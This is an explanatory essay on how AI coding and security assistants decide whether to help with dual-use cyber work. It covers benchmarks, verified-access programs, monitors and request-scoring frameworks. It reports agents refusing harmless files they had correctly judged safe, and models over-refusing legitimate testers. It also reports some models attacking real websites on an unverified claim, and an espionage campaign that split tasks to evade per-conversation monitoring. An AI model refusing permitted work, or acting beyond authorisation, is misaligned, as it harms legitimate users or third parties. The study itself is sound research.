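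The agents in these cases judged the evidence correctly but still made a mistake. The second user's agents reached the right conclusion about each file and refused anyway, so no evidence of innocence in the repository could have helped.

Repeating the reminder for every file made the problem worse. If an agent misread it once in every 100 files, with each error independent, a job that required reading 50 files would fail about 39 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). Checking files one at a time is also a poor way to find a harmful project whose parts look harmless separately. Another commenter added that tests for security flaws may have to contain mild attacks, so developers trying to make their code safer are especially likely to set off such checks.

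Anthropic removed the reminder in version 2.1.126. In its release notes for 1 May, Anthropic (2026) explained that the reminder could cause "spurious refusals" on older models, as well as unnecessary comments that a file was not malware. It later admitted in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had been "overconstraining" Claude Code more generally. For example, it had given conflicting instructions about comments and documentation, which made the model think harder about what the user wanted.

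Adding "if the file is malware" to the sentence about refusing would probably have prevented most of the refusals. It would not have helped an authorised attacker who needs the assistant to improve tools that may be malware by any ordinary definition.

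## Tests of how models respond to stated purposes and authorisation

The Claude Code agents that refused to edit ordinary server code had correctly judged the files harmless. The refusals alone would not have revealed this, because an agent that mistook the code for malware would also have refused. Likewise, researchers who count refusals of honest users can measure how large the problem is, but they can't tell from the count what causes it.

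### Three explanations for a refusal

Suppose a tester at the firm in repository A asks for the password script and explains that the client has agreed, but the assistant refuses. The assistant may have reacted to the wording, because requests about guessing passwords resemble harmful ones whoever sends them. It may have understood the explanation but distrusted it because it could not check whether the client had agreed. Or it may have misread the available evidence, for example by opening the scope document and wrongly concluding that the staging server was not listed.

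Each cause needs a different remedy. If the assistant reacts to words, its developer has to retrain it. If it does not accept claims of permission, the firm needs a way to prove them. If it misreads documents, better proof will not help much, and the developer might do better to have an ordinary program look up the server in the list.

### Requests from a cyber defence competition

Campbell and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on requests from the student competition described earlier. Claude refused 19.5 per cent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent.

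They searched the requests for eleven words that attackers often use, such as "exploit" and "payload". The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing one of these words and 11.2 per cent of the others, which is the 2.72-fold difference mentioned earlier. They also searched for eleven phrases that suggest permission, such as "authorized" and "our network". The students did have permission, but the models refused 21.8 per cent of requests with such a phrase and 11.6 per cent of those without.

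Students may have mentioned permission mainly when they were asking for something alarming. To test this, the researchers had a language model remove the claims from refused requests and keep the technical content. The refusal rate for this group fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent, so the claims themselves seem to have made refusals more likely. However, the researchers do not report sending the refused requests again unchanged. Models often answer differently on a second attempt, so some of the fall could be due to chance.

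When a request contained both an alarming word and a claim of permission, the models refused half the time, compared with 28.7 per cent for alarming words alone. This is the most striking result but also the weakest, because the published percentages imply that only about ten requests contained both, and that the models refused about five of them.

The method of counting refusals may also exaggerate the effect of alarming words. A program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals. In a sample of 200 answers, it labelled 50 per cent as refusals, while human readers labelled 35 per cent. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits but consider the patterns sound. The patterns can be relied on only if the program made mistakes equally often on both kinds of request. Its list of phrases included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful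 explanation of a payload might easily contain.

The models responded to more than individual words. When the researchers predicted refusals from the alarming words and permission phrases, they scored 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they used a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning, they scored 0.827. An apparent reaction to words is therefore often a reaction to the subject. The models refused 34.3 per cent of requests about analysing malware and none about analysing logs.

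Campbell and colleagues suggest that claims of permission may have backfired because they mark a request as sensitive, or because they resemble the false claims people use to trick models. Their data cannot show which is right, because adding a claim changes both the wording and what the model has been told. Misreading a scope document is an unlikely explanation, since each request was a single message without one.

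### Four stated purposes for the same task

*CyberDualEval* tests newer models on software with known flaws. For each flaw, an agent receives separate requests to explain it, write a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and write an exploit that uses it to attack. Three security experts scored how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a working attack. The researchers count requests for explanations and lower-scoring proofs of concept as safe, and all others as risky.

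In 50 of the tasks, a short statement of purpose preceded each request. The user was supposedly doing university coursework, defending an employer's software, testing a client's systems with permission, or measuring the model's abilities. Five models received each version, and no extra document supported the statements.

Stating a purpose made little difference to the responses of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without a stated purpose, but its compliance with safe requests fell from 53.4 per cent without one to between 37.0 and 50.7 per cent with one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests when a purpose was stated, with its refusal rate falling from 54.5 per cent to between 20.8 and 50.6 per cent.

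These percentages are based on small numbers of requests. The 50 tasks contain 73 safe requests and 77 risky ones. Opus 5.5 went from helping with 39 safe requests to helping with between 27 and 37, and Terra went from refusing 42 risky requests to refusing between 16 and 39. Each model attempted each request only once, so a change of two or three could easily be chance, but changes of 12 and 26 are much harder to explain that way.

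These results may reveal little about the models' own judgement, however. In the main test of all 430 tasks, the developers' separate filters produced 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals by models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the 50 tasks without stated purposes, filters produced 43 of Terra's 44 refusals. The largest fall in Terra's refusals must therefore have come mostly from the filter stopping it less often, and may not reflect any judgement by the model about whether the user was telling the truth.

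In the main test, 863 of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals were immediate. The agent had no chance to open the files in the folder, so a signed scope document there would have made no difference to those requests.

Whether these changes were mistakes depends on the request. The researchers count every exploit request as one a model should refuse, but a tester working for a client may have a good reason to need an exploit. Still, it is reasonable to think that an unsupported statement should not be enough to obtain such dangerous help, and on that view Terra's change was a mistake. The change in Opus 5.5 is harder to defend, because the requests it refused were low-risk regardless of who sent them.

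### How earlier answers affect the next one

A model's response can also change when the user's request and purpose stay the same. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 150 questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site. Three experts classified 50 as benign, 50 as ambiguous and 50 as high-risk. The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, and counted full help, limited help, refusals and blocks by the provider separately.

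In one experiment, the researchers gave each model a conversation in which the user had already asked the same question twice and received replies the researchers had invented. The models fully complied with 75.3 per cent of the ambiguous questions when there was no earlier conversation, 57.8 per cent after two refusals, and 81.0 per cent after two acceptances.

The user's messages were identical in both conversations, so the difference came from the replies attributed to the assistant. Those replies contained no new facts about who the user was or what they wanted, so a model estimating intent from evidence should have given much the same answer after either history. Instead, the models seem to have used earlier decisions as a guide to the next one. One mistaken refusal could therefore make another more likely in the same session.

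A smaller repeat, with 20 questions and five models, confirmed that earlier refusals reduced compliance, but not that earlier acceptances raised it above the level for a question asked on its own. The effect also depended on the kind of question. After two refusals, the models still fully answered benign questions in 397 of 400 cases.

In another experiment, the user worked through a task in stages, asking first for an explanation, then whether the idea was feasible, then for a limited proof of concept, and finally for another version. Compliance fell from 74.2 per cent for the original question on its own to 57.2 per cent at the end of the conversation. It fell for six models and rose for GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol.

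The conversation may have helped some models see what the steps added up to. Of the 105 answers that changed from full help to refusal, 57 referred to earlier parts of the conversation, compared with 14 of the 298 that remained fully helpful. But full help with benign tasks also fell, from 199 to 180 cases out of 200, so the models were not only detecting harmful plans. The request itself also changes, because the last message asks for another proof of concept, while the original question may have asked for less.

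*CyberDualEval* includes a similar test of GPT-5.6 Terra, in which the agent kept its earlier conversation as it moved from explaining a flaw to exploiting it. The agent correctly refused only three fewer of the 77 requests, a drop of 3.9 percentage points. The effect of a long conversation evidently depends on the model and on how the conversation unfolds.

### Looking at the target before deciding

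An agent with web access can examine a website itself instead of relying on what the user says about it. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) argue that it should do this before deciding whether to attack the site. They would always allow attacks on obvious practice sites and always refuse attacks on government, healthcare, power and transport systems. For everything else, they would have the agent consider the context.

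The researchers tested eight models from American companies. Some tests used crude practice pages that appeared under the addresses of real websites, and an agent that examined these pages could have seen that they were harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max refused every time, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13 per cent of the time, but Jones and colleagues attribute this to a general willingness to attack, not to a better understanding of the situation.

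Other tests used real websites to which the researchers had added their own flawed pages. Six of the eight models now refused in 5 per cent of runs or fewer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused. In a separate check, the researchers showed each model what it had seen when it first opened the site and asked whether the site was real. Although Opus 4.5 had never refused, it recognised the site as real in 85 per cent of cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did so in 98 per cent.

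When the researchers asked the models why they had gone ahead, permission stated in the prompt was among the most common reasons they gave. In tests where the agent only had to plan an assessment of a real site, 69 per cent of the explanations also mentioned a defensive purpose that was not in the prompt. The models gave these explanations afterwards, and the real causes may differ. Still, the explanations suggest that a model can attribute an innocent purpose to a user who has stated none.

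Only 18 of 800 runs showed the behaviour Jones and colleagues wanted, in which the agent investigates the site, recognises it as real and refuses. That figure depends on their rule that some sectors, including those of all the test sites, are off limits whatever permission the user has. Under this rule, an agent should refuse even a hospital's own security tester who has the hospital's written consent. They justify the rule by arguing that an agent cannot reliably verify consent and that users can easily forge documents.

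Jones and colleagues give an example in which someone claims to be a security engineer at Wikipedia and asks Claude Code to test the login system on a staging site. Claude Code refuses because it cannot verify the person's job or authorisation. The researchers consider this refusal appropriate. By contrast, the models that attacked real sites relied on a statement in the prompt.

### When the permission is genuine

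Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SUDOBENCH*, tested how models behave when they have trustworthy information about permission. The test consists of 135 pairs of scenarios about office work at an invented consulting firm. In one pair, a user asks an agent to read a memo and carry out the tasks in it, which include emailing a client's contact list to a senior colleague. In one version the memo's author is the firm's Head of Strategy, and in the other it is an outsider whose identity is unverified. The request and the memo are otherwise identical.

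The agent should send the list only in the first version. It must get both versions right to pass, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Other pairs differ in whether the user has permission for the action, or whether a verified colleague's memo asks for something outside that session's permissions.

The researchers varied how much context the model saw. With no context, the two versions looked the same. A source label showed who had written each document and whether the software running the agent had verified that person. A permission list showed which actions the session allowed. The researchers also calculated what would happen if a separate program blocked every forbidden action. The table gives averages for ten models.

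| What the model received | Completed authorised requests | Handled unauthorised requests correctly | Got both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 61.0% | 40.1% | 5.8% |
| Source labels | 63.2% | 54.4% | 20.1% |
| Permission list | 61.0% | 83.3% | 45.9% |
| Labels and list | 62.9% | 85.6% | 49.3% |
| Labels and list, with forbidden actions blocked | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% |

Without context, the models acted on about 60 per cent of both authorised and unauthorised requests. With the labels and the list as evidence of permission, they acted on far fewer unauthorised requests, about 14 per cent, but completed only slightly more authorised ones, 63 per cent.

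The instructions may explain part of this. They told the model to ignore requests from unverified sources and to refuse any action missing from the permission list, but did not tell it to go ahead when the source was verified and the action was on the list. The models seem to have followed these instructions. In a rerun of one group of scenarios, they cited the label or the list in 87 to 92 per cent of correct refusals.

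To find out why authorised requests failed, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 500 failures. In 22 per cent, the model being tested objected that the material was sensitive, for example because it was personnel data, and ignored the evidence of permission. The researchers may have encouraged this by marking the personnel and finance folders as "restricted" in their description of the firm's files.

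In another 12 per cent, the model misread the evidence, for example by claiming that the user lacked a permission that was on the list. Such mistakes made up 4 per cent of failures with source labels alone and 15 per cent with both labels and list, which gave the models more evidence to misread. The added evidence reduced objections about sensitive material from 27 to 18 per cent.

The remaining failures are harder to explain. A third had other causes, such as the model treating a file as empty or asking the user to clarify the task. The cause of another third was unclear, partly because Opus 4.7 was given only the first 200 to 250 characters of each answer. With both kinds of context, 15 per cent of failures on authorised requests happened because the agent reached the five-turn limit. Some of these agents had tried to open a file that the test did not provide. The 37 per cent failure rate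 therefore overstates how often the models deliberately refused.

Results also varied widely between models. With both kinds of context, GPT-5.4 refused nearly every unauthorised request but completed only a third of the authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79 per cent of authorised requests but refused only 32 per cent of unauthorised ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained most from the evidence, which raised its completion rate for authorised requests from 31.9 to 60.0 per cent. These tests date from April and May 2026, so newer models may do better.

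In Zhao and Lin's office tests, the agent had to find the record that settled whether an action was permitted. Siu and colleagues gave the agent the deciding information directly, so the agent's failures in their tests are less likely to come from a poor search.

### Which design can separate the explanations

The five tests differ in what the researchers changed between one request and the next, and this limits what each result can explain.

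| Test | What changed | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Words and claims in honest requests | Whether claims affect refusals, but not whether models dislike the wording or disbelieve the claim |
| *CyberDualEval* | The stated purpose of a task | Whether the purpose affects the outcome, but not whether the model believed it |
| Yang and colleagues | The assistant's earlier replies | Whether earlier decisions affect the answer to the same request |
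| Jones and colleagues | The target, its address and the task | Whether agents examine a target and act on what they find |
| Siu and colleagues | The verified author or the listed permissions | Whether models use evidence when the wording is the same |

Matched pairs are the best of these designs for telling whether a model is reacting to words or failing to use evidence. If a model refuses both versions of a request, the one fact that differs between them cannot be the reason. If it acts on the authorised version and refuses the other, that fact must have affected its response, unless the result is chance. The model's stated reason can then help show whether it objected to the subject or misread the list.

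But Siu and colleagues did not test ordinary users' unsupported claims of permission, so their main results cannot measure distrust. A fuller experiment could give each model eight versions of the password script request. The wording would be either neutral or alarming, and each wording would come with no information about permission, a bare claim of permission, permission that the assistant could verify, or a verified statement that the owner had refused.

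If alarming wording causes refusals, the model would refuse more often when the request uses it, even with verified permission. If the problem is unverified permission, a bare claim would make no difference, but the model would help once it could verify the permission. If the model misreads evidence, it would make mistakes even with neutral wording and verified permission, and might give a reason that contradicts the record. The same model could show all three patterns at different times, so the researchers would have to repeat each version of the test many times. They would also have to record whether the model or a separate filter had refused.

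### Is it a mistake to ignore a bare claim?

The three models in *CyberDualEval* that barely responded to a stated purpose may have behaved sensibly, at least in that respect, since a claim that takes no effort to make is weak evidence.

Ignoring a claim is also sensible when better evidence contradicts it. Siu and colleagues put false statements about authorship or permission into documents while the models could also see the genuine labels and list. The ten models followed the false statements in only 25 of 300 runs, and six never followed them. But DeepSeek V3.2 followed 9 of 15 false grants of permission.

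Treating a claim as evidence against the user is harder to justify, because it makes sense only if dishonest users make such claims more often than honest ones. Campbell and colleagues studied only honest users, so their results cannot establish whether this is true. Even if it is, the effect should usually be small. Suppose dishonest users are 1.2 times as likely to claim permission, as in the earlier example, and the assistant refuses when the chance of harm exceeds 10 per cent. The claim should then change the assistant's answer only if it had put the chance between about 8.5 and 10 per cent before considering the claim. In the competition, removing the claims cut the refusal rate by eight percentage points. Unless an unusual number of requests fell within that narrow range, or much of the drop was chance, the models were treating the claims as far more suspicious than this example assumes.

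A claim can be useful even if the assistant doesn't believe it, because it may help the assistant decide what to check. Suppose the tester in repository A mentions that the client has agreed, so the assistant checks the scope document. If the document lists a different server, the assistant has good reason not to rely on the claim.

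## What monitors and identity checks add to the evidence

The files in a repository can't prove who is using it, but the company that provides the assistant is sometimes better able to find out. It may have records of what the same account did earlier, it can compare those records with other accounts' records, and it can ask customers to prove who they are.

### What a monitor can see

Suppose the user of repository B gets his password script on Monday, then opens a new session on Tuesday and asks for a program that sorts bank accounts by balance. The second request looks harmless by itself, but a monitor with access to both sessions can link it to the password script, and the combination is good reason for concern. The monitor might also detect that forty user accounts, all opened that morning, have uploaded the same customer list. A consultant investigating a leak would have no obvious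 reason to use so many accounts.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. The tasks looked innocent separately, and investigators could see the harm only when they considered many of them together.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that looks for related activity across many accounts. In simulated traffic, it caught misuse that a monitor reading one conversation at a time tended to miss, and caught it about 30 per cent earlier. Its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large. The tasks it had to catch came from hacking exercises, which the researchers declared off limits for the test. The results show that the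 monitor can recognise a job split across accounts, but they don't establish that it can tell a criminal's job from an authorised tester's.

*Magnet* (2026) recommends that monitors treat intent as a separate question and concentrate on what a user has produced with the system's help over time. A false explanation doesn't change that record. But the firm in A would accumulate much the same tools as a thief, so somebody still has to find out whether the firm has permission.

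A monitor can compare only what the company has kept. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. A monitor that relies on 30-day logs cannot compare a customer's current request with one made several months earlier.

A monitor also cannot use a fact about the user that nobody has collected. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month.

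### What a monitor lacks

The assistant can usually learn more about the job than a monitor on the company's servers, because the assistant can open the project's files, while the monitor has access only to what reaches those servers. If the assistant never opens A's scope document, the monitor can't read it. A classifier that examines only the latest request can also miss an explanation the user gave an hour earlier. The assistant can ask which server the script is for before running it, while an investigator who finds something odd in last month's records can ask only after the script has run.

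Investigators may also have an incomplete picture. When Anthropic studied accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, it examined only the 832 for which it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques thoroughly.

A long history can also mislead a monitor. Suppose a classifier flags 30 per cent of an attacker's requests, 25 per cent of a professional tester's and 1 per cent of everyone else's. It then flags an attacker's requests 30 times as often as an ordinary user's, but only 1.2 times as often as a tester's. A few flags will distinguish an attacker from an ordinary user but not from a tester, and further flags from the same job may add little evidence. The monitor therefore needs information about which group the user belongs to, which an identity check can help provide.

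### The argument for verified access

Wybitul argues that access to dual-use help should depend on verified facts about the user, because a dishonest user can invent any context that a safety system infers from the chat. Better training doesn't solve the problem, because the model still has only the user's account as evidence. A passport check or a professional certificate is much harder to fake.

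Under Wybitul's proposal, experts would sort sensitive subjects into categories by risk, and the company would choose a check for each category. Most content would remain open to everyone. For moderate risks, an identity check costing less than two dollars would leave a record for investigators and deter some people. For high risks, users would need a relevant qualification, such as an official certificate for handling dangerous organisms. The company would refuse users who lacked one and tell them which check they had to pass. If the classifier's result was uncertain, the company might answer but keep fuller records.

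Wybitul expects honest users to benefit if the company requires verification only for requests it would otherwise have refused, since those who don't want to be checked can still accept the refusal. This is right as long as the company doesn't start refusing more people once it can offer verification.

Requiring verification for help that everyone can get now would inconvenience honest users, though Wybitul thinks the inconvenience can be small. Even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only an estimated 0.85 per cent of queries, and an existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5 per cent. But these figures are averages over all queries, and the crude system might interrupt half of a microbiologist's daily work. Wybitul presents the framework as a high-level proposal and has not tested it.

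The invented figures for repository B suggest how much evidence a credential could add. Suppose 30 per cent of honest users with a folder like B have proved that they work for a testing firm, and 0.1 per cent of harmful ones appear to have done so, by stealing an account or using a false identity. The likelihood ratio is 1/300, which would reduce the estimate for B from 33 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent. A missing credential would raise the estimate only to 41 per cent, because most honest users lack one too.

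### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

OpenAI and Anthropic both began offering verified access for security work in 2026. OpenAI announced its programme in February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The programme first used automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August, OpenAI introduced two levels, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*, 2026). Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April with Claude Opus 4.7, and in October it replaced its single access level with three.

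The table gives the position in late 2026, based on the help pages of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | What the company checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Also evidence of security work, such as a testing accreditation, and a statement that staff have had background checks |
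| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, in a review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Identity of individuals; organisations may have to describe their abilities and planned work |
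| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security assessments | Separate approval based on the organisation, its work and the risk |

Anthropic's levels apply to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol require Daybreak Red, which also gives access to OpenAI's specialised security models. An approved user still has to turn Daybreak on for a request.

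To get the password script from Claude, the firm in repository A would need Red Team Access and separate approval to do work for clients. A small firm with no accreditation can qualify if it has been a registered business for a year, advertises its testing services and employs at least two certified testers. It also needs a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns that high demand is causing delays. OpenAI allows approved users to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but it doesn't allow them to share their access with customers.

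If he works alone, the consultant in B could apply only for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. Both cover incident response, but neither lists attacks on login pages as a use. Anthropic would also require separate approval for the work he does for the companies that lost their data. Even if he is honest and proves his identity, he might not get the script.

Approval doesn't establish what a particular job is for, either. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that trusted access determines which models a customer can use, not the scope of a test. It advises developers to compare each sensitive action with the approved scope before an agent takes it. The firm's credential makes its scope document easier to believe, but the assistant still has to read it. Anthropic also bans some activities at every level, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, under rules based on the content of the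 request.

### False alarms in 2026

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with classifiers that automatically blocked requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk security work, partly to prepare for the release of stronger models. SC Media reported user complaints that the classifiers also blocked ordinary programming, structural biology and teaching material on security. Cursor, a coding tool that offers Claude, received similar complaints on its forum. In the thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, one user was told that Anthropic's stricter filters were to blame and that there were "a lot of false positives on legit code".

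Fable 5's wide safety margin already blocked some harmless requests. Anthropic added a new classifier when it restored the model in July, and says this classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, so an honest user may get a worse answer instead of no answer.

Codex users had the same trouble. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an article on an independent blog, mentions dozens of GitHub reports of false alarms. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) gives examples from ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing how a project stores its passwords and assessing a known flaw in a library. People rarely file a report when a classifier works properly, so these complaints can't show how common the mistakes were. OpenAI expects its safeguards for the most capable security models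 to affect only a small portion of traffic, but acknowledges that they are "still being calibrated" and may flag legitimate research.

A false alarm does more harm when it affects the whole account. OpenAI says that a large number of risky-looking requests can trigger extra checks on everything the user sends to certain models, even if it has nothing to do with security. Professional testers tend to send many such requests. OpenAI may also temporarily cut off an entire organisation from its most capable security models if the organisation hasn't given each user a separate identifier. It adds that a warning doesn't mean it has found that the user broke its rules, and that users can contact support about repeated false alarms.

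Anthropic has since reduced the interruptions, as it did when it removed the malware reminder from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60 per cent fewer security interventions per session with the September models. These figures count only interruptions, so they don't show whether the new classifiers miss harmful requests more often. Anthropic still chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, though the company expects fewer false alarms than Fable 5 produced at launch.

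### Privacy

An identity check can attach a person's real name to everything they ask. Wybitul accepts that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models. Clio groups conversations by subject and summarises each group. *Clio* (2024) analysed millions of conversations and found coordinated misuse such as automated spam from multiple accounts. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, Clio removes personal details, discards groups with few chats or users, and has a language model check what is left for leaks.

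These protections work better for finding broad patterns than for judging one person. A summary that omits small groups may omit a lone attacker, and the company has to identify an account before it can ban it.

Anthropic requires most members of its verification programme to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse. This is awkward for a testing firm, whose conversations may describe weaknesses that its clients haven't fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. That would reduce the risk of a leak from Anthropic's servers, but it wouldn't satisfy a firm that objects to any monitoring.

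### Independent researchers and students

Some honest people can't pass the checks. OpenAI turns down applicants under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An independent researcher can't apply for Red, so GPT-6.2 Astra will refuse them more often than it refuses an equally skilled tester at an approved firm. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, neither of which depends on the organisation's honesty.

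One reply is that many people don't need the strongest models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a small, open model can give people who are learning about AI most of the educational benefit with much less potential for misuse. The same is probably true of a student guessing passwords on a practice machine. The argument is less persuasive for an independent researcher looking for undiscovered flaws, who may need the best model available.

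Other replies would widen access. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits and open-source maintainers to request subsidised access but doesn't guarantee it. A subsidy lowers the price but doesn't help people who lack a required document. Until access is wider, a monitor shouldn't count a missing credential as evidence against people who had no way to get one.

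### Stolen and misused accounts

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). A thief can't copy the passkey from the device, so a stolen password is not enough to sign in. OpenAI has moved the deadline from 1 September 2026 to 1 October. Honest users who lose every sign-in method and recovery key may lose their accounts permanently. Anthropic requires the organisations it approves to replace the keys that their programs use at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will tighten the sign-in rules for Defense Access.

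OpenAI can make mistakes too. It found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again. It apologised for the disruption but didn't promise to restore their access.

No sign-in rule stops the rightful owner of an account from misusing it. A dishonest employee of the firm in A could log in with his own key. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that developers could require regular revalidation, or grant access only until a particular job is finished. This would limit how long he could misuse his access, but not what he did in the meantime. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules, but the misuse may go unnoticed. If it were noticed, the employee's verified identity would help investigators find him and his employer, but they would still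 need the scope document to establish that he had gone beyond the test.

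## Rules that judge the request instead of the requester

A dishonest employee with a verified account can still lie about what a task is for, and most users have no credentials to show. Some researchers conclude that an assistant should judge what the user is asking for, or what its own answer would allow somebody to do, without trying to infer intent at all.

### The case for ignoring intent

Users' claims are hard to check, and dishonest users learn which ones work. An assistant could therefore ignore all such claims, so that typing "authorised test" would give no one an advantage.

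Linder and colleagues show that whether a model carries out a request can depend on the explanation that comes with it. Three leading models carried out their request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names containing words like "password", download them, and delete the last day's activity logs. All three refused when an openly malicious introduction preceded the same request, so a thief could get the models' help by leaving out the introduction.

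The refusals were reasonable, since the user had announced a bad purpose. The other answers are the problem, because caution was justified before anyone mentioned a purpose. Security experts thought that honest users would seldom make this request and that it had little defensive value.

### Five scores for a request

Linder and colleagues propose scoring each request on five dimensions, based on its technical content and not on the user's stated purpose.

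| Dimension | What it estimates | Scale, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | None or almost none, minimal, meaningful, full or nearly full |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user meant to attack | Negligible, low, medium, high, critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that a correct answer would demonstrate | Non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert |
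| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's defences | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would send such a request | Extremely rare, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common |

The example for the first dimension is a request to scan a private codebase. Looking for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit for each flaw contributes meaningfully. If the model also has to find vulnerable targets on the internet and attack them, it does nearly all the work of the attack.

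The first three dimensions are used together to estimate how useful the answer would be to an attacker, which depends on how much it raises his chance of success and how much harm he would then do. Help with a simple task raises his chance only slightly, because he could probably manage it himself. The value to defenders depends on the benefit of each answer and the number of honest people who need it. Complexity also affects this value, because help with a difficult task can give inexperienced defenders abilities they would otherwise lack.

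The researchers developed the dimensions by looking for pairs of requests that had identical scores but seemed to deserve different responses, then revising the scheme to separate them. In one pair, both users want a program to start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques classify the two requests identically, but the framework rates the Cisco request as riskier, more difficult and less common among honest users.

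### From scores to a decision

A company must choose a policy to turn the scores into an answer. Linder and colleagues give three sample policies as decision trees. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two use all five dimensions, and one is more permissive than the other.

In a benign example, a user asks the model to review a DNS configuration file, which helps direct traffic and email for an organisation's domain names. If performance would not suffer too much, the model should suggest settings that protect against forged records and faked email. If it is unsure, it should report on the trade-offs. The experts gave the request these scores:

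- contribution to an attack: none or almost none
- defensive benefit: significant
- offensive risk: medium
- frequency among legitimate users: quite uncommon
- complexity: practitioner level

Both five-dimension policies allow this request. The strictest policy refuses it because the risk is medium, even though the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. Linder and colleagues say this policy would certainly be too restrictive and include it only to show the range of possible policies.

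The password script could plausibly score as a meaningful contribution with medium risk, apprentice-level complexity and significant defensive benefit. The permissive policy allows a request with those scores, and the strictest refuses it. The middle policy allows it if the request is quite common among honest users and refuses it if the request is quite uncommon among them.

Using the framework therefore still means judging requesters, but as a group. Linder and colleagues treat a request that honest users rarely make as a weak sign of bad intent. They also suggest that a future version might compare how often honest and harmful users make a request, which would be another form of base rate.

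### What the framework leaves out

Experts scored the sample requests by hand, so a company would need to train a classifier to automate the scoring. Some experts thought extracting data from a particular Windows account database took an apprentice's skill, while others thought it took a practitioner's. Their estimates of frequency also depend on where they have worked, and Linder and colleagues would prefer to use data on real requests.

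The framework can also give the same scores to writing a script for the user and running it for him, though a company might want to allow only the first.

A more serious limit of Linder and colleagues' approach is that it scores each prompt separately. The tasks in the espionage campaign that used Claude Code could each have scored low for contribution and still added up to the decisive parts of an attack. Linder and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient" and want companies to add controls that work across prompts. Those controls depend on who sent which prompts, so the decision again takes the requester into account.

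### OpenAI's safe completions

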